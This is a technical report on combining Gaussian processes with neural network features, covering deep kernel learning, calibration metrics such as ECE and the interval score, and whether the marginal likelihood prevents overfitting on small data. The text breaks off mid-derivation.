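# Gaussian Processes on Neural Network Features: Uncertainty Estimates and Their Value on Small Data

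## Gaussian processes, neural network features and calibration

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that gives every prediction a mean and a variance. A neural network is a stack of layers with adjustable weights. It is good at turning a raw input, such as a photograph or a molecule, into features, a short vector of numbers from which the answer is easy to compute. Since at least 2007, researchers have fed a network's features into a GP, hoping to keep the network's ability to handle raw inputs and gain the GP's uncertainty estimates. This combination would be most useful on small data, which here means a few dozen to a few thousand labelled examples for the task. A model with so few examples will get many inputs wrong, and a user who can tell which predictions are unreliable can measure again or ask an expert.

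### What a Gaussian process predicts

Suppose each training target is the value of an unknown function plus Gaussian noise, $y_n = f(x_n) + \epsilon_n$, with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$. A GP treats $f$ itself as random: its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two functions pin that distribution down. The mean function gives the expected value of $f$ at each input before any data arrive, and users commonly set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and so settles how much an observation at one input affects the prediction at another. A standard choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

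$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from its mean. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be for their outputs to be nearly uncorrelated.

Conditioning on $N$ observed targets leaves another normal distribution. Write $K$ for the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give the standard result, which for a single new input reads

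$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The predictive mean is a weighted sum of the observed targets. The predictive variance equals the prior variance $k(x_*,x_*)$ minus a reduction due to the data, which is never negative. Factorizing the $N \times N$ kernel matrix for $N$ training examples takes time that grows as $N^3$, which is rarely a problem with a few hundred examples.

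One observation is enough to see the formulas at work. Take $\ell = 1$, $\sigma_f^2 = 1$, noise variance 0.1 and a single data point, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$. The matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is then just the number 1.1. At $x_* = 0.5$ the kernel value is $\exp(-0.125) \approx 0.88$, so the mean is $0.88/1.1 \approx 0.80$ and the variance is $1 - 0.78/1.1 \approx 0.29$. Further out, the observation stops mattering:

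| New input | Kernel value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At $x = 3$ the GP returns to its prior, with a mean near zero and the full variance of 1. These variances are for the noise-free function, and the variance of a new noisy measurement is 0.1 higher. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) plots the same behaviour for five observations, with a band that collapses near the data and widens in the gaps.

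The variance formula does not include the targets $y$. If the observation had been 5 instead of 1, the mean at 0.5 would have been about 4, but the variance would still have been 0.29. The error bar depends only on the kernel and where the training inputs lie, so a wrong kernel gives wrong error bars. With a length scale of 0.2 instead of 1, the same data point barely reduces the variance at 0.5, leaving it at 0.998.

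### How the data choose the kernel settings

Somebody therefore has to pick $\ell$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$, and the usual method is to maximise the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the GP assigns to the training targets after averaging over all its functions. Because the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the average has a closed form, which *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) derives with all its constants:

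$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures data fit and shrinks towards zero when the targets look typical of the GP. The log-determinant is the complexity penalty. It is large when the kernel treats the training points as nearly independent, because such a GP spreads its probability over many possible datasets and assigns little to each. The last term is a constant.

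Two data points show the trade-off between fit and complexity. With the settings above and observations at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, we compare length scales of 1 and 0.1, leaving out the constant. If both targets equal 1, the long scale gives a fit term of −0.59 and a complexity term of +0.09, for a total of −0.50. The short scale gives −0.91 and −0.10, for a total of −1.00, so the smoother function has the higher total. If the targets are 1 and −1, the long scale's fit term drops to −2.03 and its total to −1.94, while the short scale's total stays at −1.00 and is now the higher of the two. This comparison needs no validation set, which is useful when labelled examples are scarce.

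Maximising the marginal likelihood gives a single value for each kernel setting, so the posterior variance leaves out uncertainty about the length scale, which can be large with only a few dozen data points. Ober and colleagues accept that a better marginal likelihood generally brings better predictions when there are only a handful of settings to choose. But joint training of the network and GP treats all the network's weights as kernel settings, and there can be millions of them.

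### What an ordinary network leaves out

In a typical classifier, all layers except the last form the feature extractor. They map an image of perhaps a hundred thousand pixel values to a vector of a few hundred numbers, and training arranges these vectors so that inputs with the same label tend to be close together. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into positive numbers that add up to one. Plain GPs struggle with images because their kernels compare raw pixels, and two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. This makes it attractive to apply the kernel to a network's features instead.

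The softmax output looks like a probability, and it may be a decent one on inputs close to the training data. Its limits are easier to see if we split uncertainty into two kinds, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) does in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Data uncertainty is noise in the measurements or labels, and more examples of the same sort do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, a classifier that has seen a hundred dogs and one cat has too little information about cats, and more cats would fix that. In the GP formulas, $\sigma_n^2$ represents data uncertainty and the posterior variance represents epistemic uncertainty.

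An ordinary network has nothing that corresponds to the posterior variance. Training ends with a single setting of the weights, though many other settings would have fitted the same few examples about as well and would disagree elsewhere. For example, suppose a two-class classifier with one input has training data between −2 and 2 and a fitted score of $2x$ for class A. It gives class A a probability of 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.999999998 at $x = 10$, where it has no data. Unlike the GP in the example above, this classifier becomes more certain with distance from its data. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports the view that piecewise-linear activation functions, which most deep networks use, are a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data. The lack is clearer in regression, where a network that minimises squared error outputs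 one number and no spread. A second output for the variance helps with noise, but Valdenegro-Toro points out that the network also learns this variance from the training data, so it is meaningless outside their range.

Two common remedies keep the network, and this report compares both with the GP throughout. A deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times, typically five, from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. The spread of the members' predictions for an input estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

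Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Monte Carlo dropout also applies it at prediction time, so repeated passes on the same input give different outputs. The spread of these outputs indicates uncertainty, as disagreement between members does in an ensemble.

### Scoring an error bar

Each of these methods produces probabilities or intervals, which then need to be evaluated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so the outcome of a single 70% forecast cannot show that it was badly calibrated.

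The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test predictions into bins by confidence, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 50 test predictions. Thirty have confidence 0.95, and 27 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.90 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The other twenty have confidence 0.75, and 13 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, and the classifier is overconfident in both groups.

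A useless model can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). Lane gives the example of a dataset with 60% of its examples in one class, where a classifier that gives that class a probability of 60% for every input has an ECE of zero. Valdenegro-Toro's regression counterpart, a model that predicts the dataset's mean with an enormous variance, would not be calibrated, because its 50% intervals would cover nearly all the targets. A model that predicts the mean and spread of all the targets for every input does pass the calibration test.

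It is harder to get a misleadingly good score on the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a classifier, NLL is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It penalises confident errors heavily. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer at 0.60 adds 0.92 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 0.99 adds 4.6. Lane objects that NLL mixes accuracy with calibration and that a single point can change it substantially. On 50 test points, one error at 0.99, which could come from a mislabelled example, adds 0.09 to the average. For comparison, a model that is 80% accurate and always outputs 0.80 has an average NLL of 0.50.

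For regression, the counterpart of accuracy within a bin is interval coverage, the fraction of test targets that fall inside their predicted intervals. A 95% interval should cover about 95% of them. Coverage ignores width, so people pair it with the interval score, which Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, use for 95% intervals. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$,

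$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - U,\,0),$$

and lower is better. At 95% the factor $2/\alpha$ is 40. In the one-observation example, the 95% interval for a new measurement at $x = 0.5$ runs from −0.42 to 2.03. A measurement of 1.2 scores the width, 2.45. A measurement of 2.5 misses by 0.47 and scores about 21.

Johnson and colleagues report the interval width and the penalty separately, which makes the score a useful diagnostic. On a buckling problem with four inputs and low noise, a plain GP with default settings and 40 training points scored 1.57, in units of the targets' standard deviation. Width contributed only 0.04 and the penalty contributed the rest, so the intervals were far too narrow. With 160 training points, the score fell to 0.06. A GP's error bars can therefore be unreliable on small data, and a hybrid that puts a GP on top of a network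 starts with the same weakness.

### Calibrated on familiar data, blind to unfamiliar data

All of these scores are normally computed on test examples from the same source as the training examples. Error bars can also flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a model that reads handwritten digits. A common score for this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

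Good calibration and good ranking can each exist without the other. A classifier that always outputs 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If a calibrated GP's variances separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, dividing them all by a hundred preserves the ranking and keeps the AUROC at 1, but makes the intervals ten times too narrow.

These failures also appear in experiments. Valdenegro-Toro reproduced a well-known 2019 test that corrupts the test images with increasing severity. The ECE of several uncertainty methods rose as the corruption got worse, with the smallest increase for ensembles. In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits with Monte Carlo dropout gave very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing. Good calibration on held-out data from the original dataset did not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates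 in either case.

### Fifty test points

Small data makes calibration harder to achieve and to check. In Valdenegro-Toro's experiments on two image datasets, ECE on the test set fell as the number of training examples per class increased. With 50 test points and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50} \approx 0.057$, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Checking calibration is harder still, because it means estimating accuracy in every bin, with fewer points in each. Coverage is also hard to check. If an interval method's true coverage is 95%, its observed coverage on 50 points has a standard error of 0.03, so observing 90% would be little evidence against the method.

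The classifier with an ECE of 0.07 would have had an ECE of 0.05 with one more correct answer among its twenty less confident predictions, and 0.03 with two more. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, so that each prediction at 0.95 or 0.75 had that chance of being right, its ECE on 50 points would average 0.05 by chance, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and random gaps therefore don't cancel. The observed 0.07 is hardly evidence of miscalibration.

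In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores matched those of a real image classifier. They drew 200 test points at a time and computed ECE with the usual 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured ECE was systematically well above its true value of zero. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that, for a fixed set of bins, the measured ECE overstates the binned model's true error on average. Binning also hides some error, because over- and underconfidence within a bin can cancel, so the net bias can be positive or negative. Roelofs and colleagues found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to confirm that a GP hybrid is well calibrated. They also used ECE to pick a correction method for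 each of ten trained networks. Ordinary ECE agreed with their best estimate of the truth three times, and an estimator that adapts the number of bins agreed seven times.

The bias also differs between the models being compared. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and finds that, above 50% accuracy, it shrinks as accuracy rises. The more accurate of two equally calibrated models therefore tends to look better calibrated.

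Smaller calibration errors take more test points to detect. Lane's review estimates that reliably detecting an error of 10% takes 500 or more test points, and an error of 2% takes 10,000, even with the better binned estimators. Medical statisticians have reached similar numbers. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, each with 100 patients and outcomes generated so that the model was exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. For calibration curves, they cite a rule of thumb of at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, which they regard as only a starting point.

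Some results are more encouraging. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of language model predictions on random subsets of a 771-item test of gender bias. The mean ECE was 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) with 50 items and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) with 500. Fifty items were enough to show that calibration was poor, but an error of 0.24 is very large, and a smaller one would be harder to detect. The standard deviation at 500 items also understates the sampling error, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 items share most of their members.

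Estimators without bins may also need fewer points. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), a kernel-based estimate from a couple of hundred images came close to the value from all 10,000. This suggests little bias, but any one set of 200 images still has sampling noise, and a different kernel method had the most bias in the comparison Lane describes. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a function that predicts whether the model is over- or underconfident at each point. For the absolute-error version of ECE, getting that direction right everywhere is enough to remove the bias. The guarantee requires fitting the function on data separate from the evaluation sample, which is difficult with only 50 spare labels.

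Benchmark studies can avoid most of this by training on few examples and testing on many. Johnson and colleagues trained on as few as 40 points and tested on 5,000. A laboratory with 200 labelled samples in total can't do this, and has to assume that the benchmark results will hold on its own data.

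## How a Gaussian process is attached to a neural network

Most hybrids run both inputs through a neural network first and then apply an ordinary kernel to the features. Write $g_w$ for the network with weights $w$, and $k$ for a standard kernel such as the squared exponential. The deep kernel is

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g_w(x),\, g_w(x')\big).$$

Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014) point out in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* that the deep kernel is valid for any weights. A kernel is valid if its matrix never implies a negative variance, and the deep kernel's matrix for a set of inputs is $k$'s matrix for their feature vectors. For fixed weights, the hybrid is therefore an ordinary GP, and the formulas for its mean and variance still apply with $g_w(x)$ in place of $x$. If training also adjusts the weights, they become extra kernel settings.

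### One training step

Deep kernel learning (DKL) chooses the network's weights and the ordinary kernel settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood. The name comes from *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015). For regression with $N$ labelled examples, one step goes as follows.

1. Run all $N$ inputs through the network to get $N$ feature vectors.
2. Compute the kernel value for every pair of feature vectors, which gives the $N \times N$ matrix $K$, and add the noise variance to its diagonal. Call the result $K_y$.
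3. Factorize $K_y$ and compute the log marginal likelihood $\mathcal{L}$.
4. Differentiate $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the entries of the matrix:
$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial K} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(K_y^{-1} y\, y^\top K_y^{-1} - K_y^{-1}\right).$$
5. Use the chain rule to carry this derivative back through the kernel to the feature vectors, and then use ordinary backpropagation to carry it on to the weights.
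6. Move the weights, length scale, signal variance and noise variance a small step uphill. The features have now changed, so the next step has to rebuild and refactorize the matrix.

A network with a single weight, $g_w(x) = wx$ with $w = 1$, illustrates the effect of the gradient. The two observations are again at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, with a length scale of 1 and noise variance of 0.1, as in the previous section. Their features are a distance 1 apart and have a kernel value of 0.61. If both targets equal 1, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $w$ is −0.65, so the step shrinks $w$ and brings the features closer together. If the targets are 1 and −1, the derivative is +2.05 and the step pushes the features apart. Over many pairs and many steps, inputs with similar targets end up near each other in feature space.

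The derivative with respect to the kernel value has two parts. The data-fit term contributes +0.34 when the targets agree and −4.11 when they disagree. The log-determinant contributes +0.72 in both cases, so it pushes towards a higher correlation between the two points whatever their targets are. This effect is central to the dispute over whether jointly trained hybrids overfit.

An ordinary training loss is a sum with one term per example, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The marginal likelihood is not such a sum, because $K_y^{-1}$ depends on all the examples together. With a few hundred examples this hardly matters, because each step can use all of them.

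Prediction takes one pass through the network to compute the new input's features, from which the usual GP formulas give both the mean and the variance. An ensemble of five networks needs five passes.

The length scale and the network have overlapping effects on the kernel, which is a nuisance in practice. If the network ends in a linear layer, doubling that layer's weights and the length scale together leaves the kernel unchanged. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, fix the length scales at the start and let the last linear layer adjust instead. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) starts the length scale at the median distance between feature vectors and uses a narrow prior to keep it close to that value. In its experiments, this was important for avoiding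 feature collapse, where a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features.

### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

The designer must still choose the network's starting weights and whether to update them. The most cautious design is to train a network in the usual way, discard its output layer, freeze the remaining weights and fit a GP to the features. The marginal likelihood is then used to choose only a few settings. However, the features are not adapted to the GP. If the network was trained on the same labelled examples as the GP, its features may also already fit the noise in those labels, which could lead the GP to underestimate the noise.

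The second design starts from a pretrained network and then trains everything jointly. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton tried both designs on the same problem, predicting the angle of a rotated face from a small grey image. They had 12,000 training images, at most 1,000 of them labelled, and tested on people who did not appear in the training set. They first trained a deep belief network, a stack of layers that learns to model its inputs without labels, on all 12,000 images. Then they either fitted a GP to its frozen features or fine-tuned its weights through the GP. The table gives the root mean squared error in degrees.

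| Labelled images | GP on raw pixels | GP on frozen features | Fine-tuned through the GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

The fine-tuned hybrid did better with 100 labels than the raw-pixel GP did with 1,000. Part of its lead over frozen features comes from a crude kernel. When Salakhutdinov and Hinton gave each feature its own length scale, the error with frozen features and 1,000 labels fell from 11.2 to 8.8, while the fine-tuned model's error barely changed. The unlabelled images came from the same source as the labelled ones, and many small-data problems lack unlabelled data like this.

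Calandra and colleagues trained the network and GP jointly from random weights, without pretraining. Their main example was a step function, which a smooth kernel fits badly. On 100 noisy points, a plain squared-exponential GP had a test error of 0.58 and the combined model had 0.02, because the network could represent the jump in its features, leaving the GP a smooth function to learn. The network had one input, six hidden units and two outputs, for a total of 26 parameters.

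Wilson and colleagues' 2015 paper is often cited for joint training, but they first trained each network on squared error and fitted a GP to its top-level features, and only then trained everything together. Their main contribution was making the method work on large datasets. They approximated the kernel by interpolating from a regular grid of points, which made computation grow linearly with the number of examples and let them train on a dataset of two million. The grid works best in few dimensions, so the last layer before the GP had only two features.

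Training a hybrid from random weights gets harder as the network gets deeper. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, could not do it with a 40-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, even with 50,000 training images. They first had to train the network with an ordinary softmax layer for 225 or 300 passes over the data, then switch to the GP. *Supervised Distributional Reduction via Optimal Transport and Dependence Maximization* (2026) describes pretraining followed by joint fine-tuning as a widely used variant.

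Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, compared joint training with frozen features on four tabular datasets of 49,000 to 581,000 examples. A GP on the frozen network raised accuracy over the plain network by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and joint fine-tuning raised it by 0.5 to 3.6. These datasets are far too large to show how the two methods compare on a few hundred examples. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), the inventors of deep kernel learning listed frozen, warm-started and end-to-end training as legitimate options and wrote that the best one depends on the architecture and the data.

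### A linear kernel is a Bayesian last layer

Suppose we keep the network's ordinary linear output layer but treat its weights as unknown. Write $h = g_w(x)$ for the feature vector, with $Q$ entries, and let the output be $f(x) = h^\top \beta$, where $\beta$ has a normal prior with mean zero and covariance $S$. Any finite set of outputs is a linear function of $\beta$, so the outputs are jointly normal, with covariance

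$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = h^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\beta\beta^\top]\, h' = h^\top S\, h'.$$

That is a GP whose kernel is linear in the features. The predictions agree too. Stack the $N$ training feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$, so that $K = H S H^\top$ and $k_* = H S h_*$. The GP variance formula becomes

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = h_*^\top\left[S - S H^\top (H S H^\top + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} H S\right] h_* = h_*^\top A^{-1} h_*, \qquad A = S^{-1} + \sigma_n^{-2} H^\top H.$$

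The second equality is the matrix inversion lemma, and $A^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of $\beta$ in Bayesian linear regression. By the same lemma, the GP mean equals $\sigma_n^{-2} h_*^\top A^{-1} H^\top y$, the regression's posterior mean prediction. A network with a probability distribution over only its output weights is said to have a Bayesian last layer, which *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) defines as Bayesian regression on learned features.

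The regression form inverts a $Q \times Q$ matrix, and the GP form inverts an $N \times N$ matrix. With 500 features, the regression form takes much less computation for 50,000 examples, while the GP form has the smaller matrix for 200 examples.

A linear kernel also gives different error bars from a squared-exponential one. With a single feature, one observation at $h = 1$, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the linear kernel gives a variance of $h^2/11$. This is 0.09 at $h = 1$, 0.82 at $h = 3$ and zero at $h = 0$, where there are no data. The squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 gives 0.09, 0.98 and 0.67 at the same three points. So the linear head's variance grows with the size of the feature vector in directions that the data have not constrained, while the squared-exponential head's grows with distance from the data. *Implicit Priors for Knowledge Sharing in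 Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) calls the linear kernel degenerate. With $Q$ features there are only $Q$ independent directions, and enough data to cover them will shrink the variance for any input whose features are of ordinary size.

The choice between a GP head and a Bayesian last layer is not a sharp one. Zhao and colleagues approximate a nonlinear kernel on each feature by its values on a finite grid, which turns the GP head into a Bayesian last layer with a larger set of kernel-shaped features. A Bayesian last layer also raises the question of whether to freeze the network. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) discusses fitting the prior and noise by marginal likelihood on fixed features, and the harder alternative of including all the earlier weights.

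### The network as the mean function

The last design leaves the kernel on the raw inputs and uses the network as the GP's mean function, in place of the customary zero. Iwata and Ghahramani (2017), in *Improving Output Uncertainty Estimation and Generalization in Deep Learning*, proposed it. Writing $g_w(X)$ for the network's outputs on the training inputs, the prediction is

$$\mu(x_*) = g_w(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\big(y - g_w(X)\big).$$

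The GP models the network's errors. Near the training data, it corrects the network's output. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the network's output, with the full prior variance. The variance formula is the same as for a plain GP. Because the kernel compares raw inputs, this design does little to improve the error bars on images.

Iwata and Ghahramani tested it on monthly climate records from 125 North American locations, predicting each of 19 variables from the others. They first trained a very small network, then trained it jointly with the GP. With 1,081 training examples, the hybrid's average test log-likelihood (higher is better) was 1.52, against 1.19 for the network alone and 0.96 for a plain GP. With 271 examples, the figures were 0.82, 0.47 and 0.75, and the plain GP beat the hybrid on nine of the 19 variables. The plain GP was an approximation with 100 reference points,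 although an exact one would have been feasible at this size. *Combining Neural Networks with Gaussian Processes for Robust and Interpretable Prediction* (Macali, Soimoiris and colleagues, 2025) applies a jointly trained version to the vibration response of a simple structure.

### Why classification needs an approximation

Everything so far assumed targets with Gaussian noise, which is what gives the marginal likelihood a closed form. A class label is not a number plus noise. The usual model gives each class its own latent function with a GP prior, and a softmax turns the latent values $f_n$ at input $x_n$ into class probabilities. The marginal likelihood is then

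$$p(y) = \int \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid f_n)\; p(f)\; df,$$

and with softmax factors in the product nobody can solve this integral exactly. The posterior over $f$ is no longer normal either. The standard remedies replace it with a normal distribution. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used a method called expectation propagation for their two-class problems. Variational inference, which most later hybrids use, picks the normal distribution $q$ that maximises a lower bound:

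$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid f_n)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is high when functions drawn from $q$ give the true labels high probability. The second penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior. In practice, $q$ describes the function's values at inducing points, a small set of reference points used in place of the full training set. The first term is now a sum over examples, so training can use random batches again. Wilson and colleagues' 2016 paper added this approach to deep kernel learning, along with several correlated outputs.

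At prediction time, the model averages the class probabilities over the distribution of $f$. Suppose a two-class model has a latent mean of 2 at some input. The predicted probability of the positive class is 0.88 with no variance and falls to about 0.72 with a variance of 9. A GP head can therefore become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, provided that the variance rises there.

Bradshaw and colleagues tested for that effect by training networks and hybrids on the MNIST handwritten digits and evaluating them on other digit images. On photographs of house numbers, a small network had 30% accuracy and an average log-likelihood of −4.69, and the matching hybrid had 28% and −2.15. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would score −2.30. On Semeion, a second set of handwritten digits, the network scored −9.61 and the hybrid −2.84. Part of this gap comes from the hybrid's output rule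 rather than the GP. Instead of using a softmax, the hybrid gave probability 0.999 to the class with the highest latent value and divided the rest equally among the others. Its log-likelihood on any single image therefore could not fall below −9.1, while the plain network's had no such limit.

Newer methods are designed to avoid the gradient-based approximation. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) replaces the softmax with a function that allows closed-form updates, so its Bayesian last layer has no learning rate to tune. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) extends a GP on network features to classification by using a Dirichlet-based method to convert the labels into approximately Gaussian regression targets.

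### Five premises

The case for using one of these hybrids on small data rests on five premises, and the following sections test them in this order.

1. The marginal likelihood restrains the network. Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it calibrates the model's complexity "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". There is some theory behind this. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) cites a proof that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to an exhaustive form of cross-validation scored by predictive log-likelihood. But Calandra and colleagues had already warned of overfitting when the parameters outnumber the data, and the smallest dataset in the 2015 paper had 2,565 examples for a network with more than 650,000 weights.

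2. Distance between features tracks novelty. A squared-exponential head gives a high variance only to inputs whose features lie far from the training features. If the network maps a shoe to the same place as a handwritten 7, the GP will be confident about the shoe. Some designs, such as those with spectral normalisation, limit how far the network can distort distances.

3. Uncertainty in the last stage alone is enough, and it is cheap. All the designs above, apart from a fully Bayesian treatment, use a single setting of the network's weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) objects that last-layer methods ignore epistemic uncertainty in the features themselves. It cites a finding that dropout in the last layer alone recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of a deep ensemble.

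4. The available data suffice to learn useful features. Salakhutdinov and Hinton had 11,000 unlabelled images to go with their 1,000 labels, and Calandra and colleagues managed with 100 points on a problem with one input. A laboratory with 200 labelled photographs and nothing else is in a worse position than either, unless it can borrow a network trained on other data.

5. No simpler model does as well. On the two smallest datasets in the 2015 paper, the hybrid with a squared-exponential kernel had the same error as its own network to two decimal places. On a third, with 5,875 examples, a plain GP with a more flexible kernel had an error of 0.00 against 0.29 for the hybrid. Pretrained tabular models, which did not exist then, have since made the comparison harder.

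## Does the marginal likelihood keep the network from overfitting?

The first premise is that the marginal likelihood keeps the network from overfitting by itself, without regularisation or cross-validation, as Wilson and colleagues claimed in 2015. This matters most on small data, where holding out 50 of 250 labelled examples to decide when to stop training leaves only 200 to train on. The claim relies on the log-determinant penalty, which works when the choice is between two length scales. But a network with thousands of weights can reshape the kernel in far more ways. The 2015 regression experiments provide little evidence about whether the penalty still works in that case, because the results table included errors and run times but no score for the error bars.

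### A data-fit term that always equals −N/2

Ober and colleagues start from a piece of algebra that applies to nearly every GP in use. Almost all kernels have the signal variance as a multiplier, so we can write $k = \sigma_f^2 \hat k$ and express the noise variance as a multiple of it, $\sigma_n^2 = \hat\sigma_n^2 \sigma_f^2$. With $\hat A = \hat K + \hat\sigma_n^2 I$, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

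$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 - \frac12\log|\hat A| - \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\, y^\top \hat A^{-1} y.$$

The last term is the data fit. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac1N\, y^\top \hat A^{-1} y,$$

and substituting this value back turns the data-fit term into $-N/2$, whatever the kernel, the network or the targets. A plain GP with 200 training points has a data-fit term of −100 once training has converged, and so does a hybrid. Any difference between their marginal likelihoods has to come from the complexity terms.

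Ober and colleagues then argue that $\sigma_f^2$ can't be lowered much without compromising the fit, so the main way to raise the marginal likelihood is to shrink $\log|\hat A|$. The determinant shrinks as the training points become more correlated. A kernel with a few hyperparameters has limited freedom to correlate them, but a network with enough weights can place the training inputs close together in feature space and still fit the targets well, because a GP with very little noise can magnify tiny differences between features. On this account, the determinant term drives overfitting, although it is meant to prevent it.

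### The reply, tested on two points

In their 2025 response, Wilson and colleagues object that the same argument would apply to a plain GP with a squared-exponential kernel. A very large length scale also makes the points highly correlated and shrinks the determinant, so by this argument every such GP should end up close to a straight line, but in practice they don't.

Their explanation is that the fitted signal variance is not a constant. It depends on the kernel and on the targets, and if we write that dependence out, the objective becomes

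$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac N2 \log\left(\frac1N\, y^\top \hat A^{-1} y\right) - \frac12\log|\hat A| - \frac N2.$$

The first term now measures data fit. It falls when the targets are unlikely under the kernel, and it can stop the correlations from growing.

Two training points are enough to check who is right. Let their correlation be $r$ and the noise-to-signal ratio 0.01, so that $\hat A$ has 1.01 on the diagonal and $r$ off it. If both targets equal 1, the fitted signal variance is $1/(1.01+r)$ and the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

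$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12 \log\frac{1.01+r}{1.01-r}.$$

If the targets are 1 and −1, the fitted signal variance is $1/(1.01-r)$ and $\mathcal{L}$ has the opposite sign.

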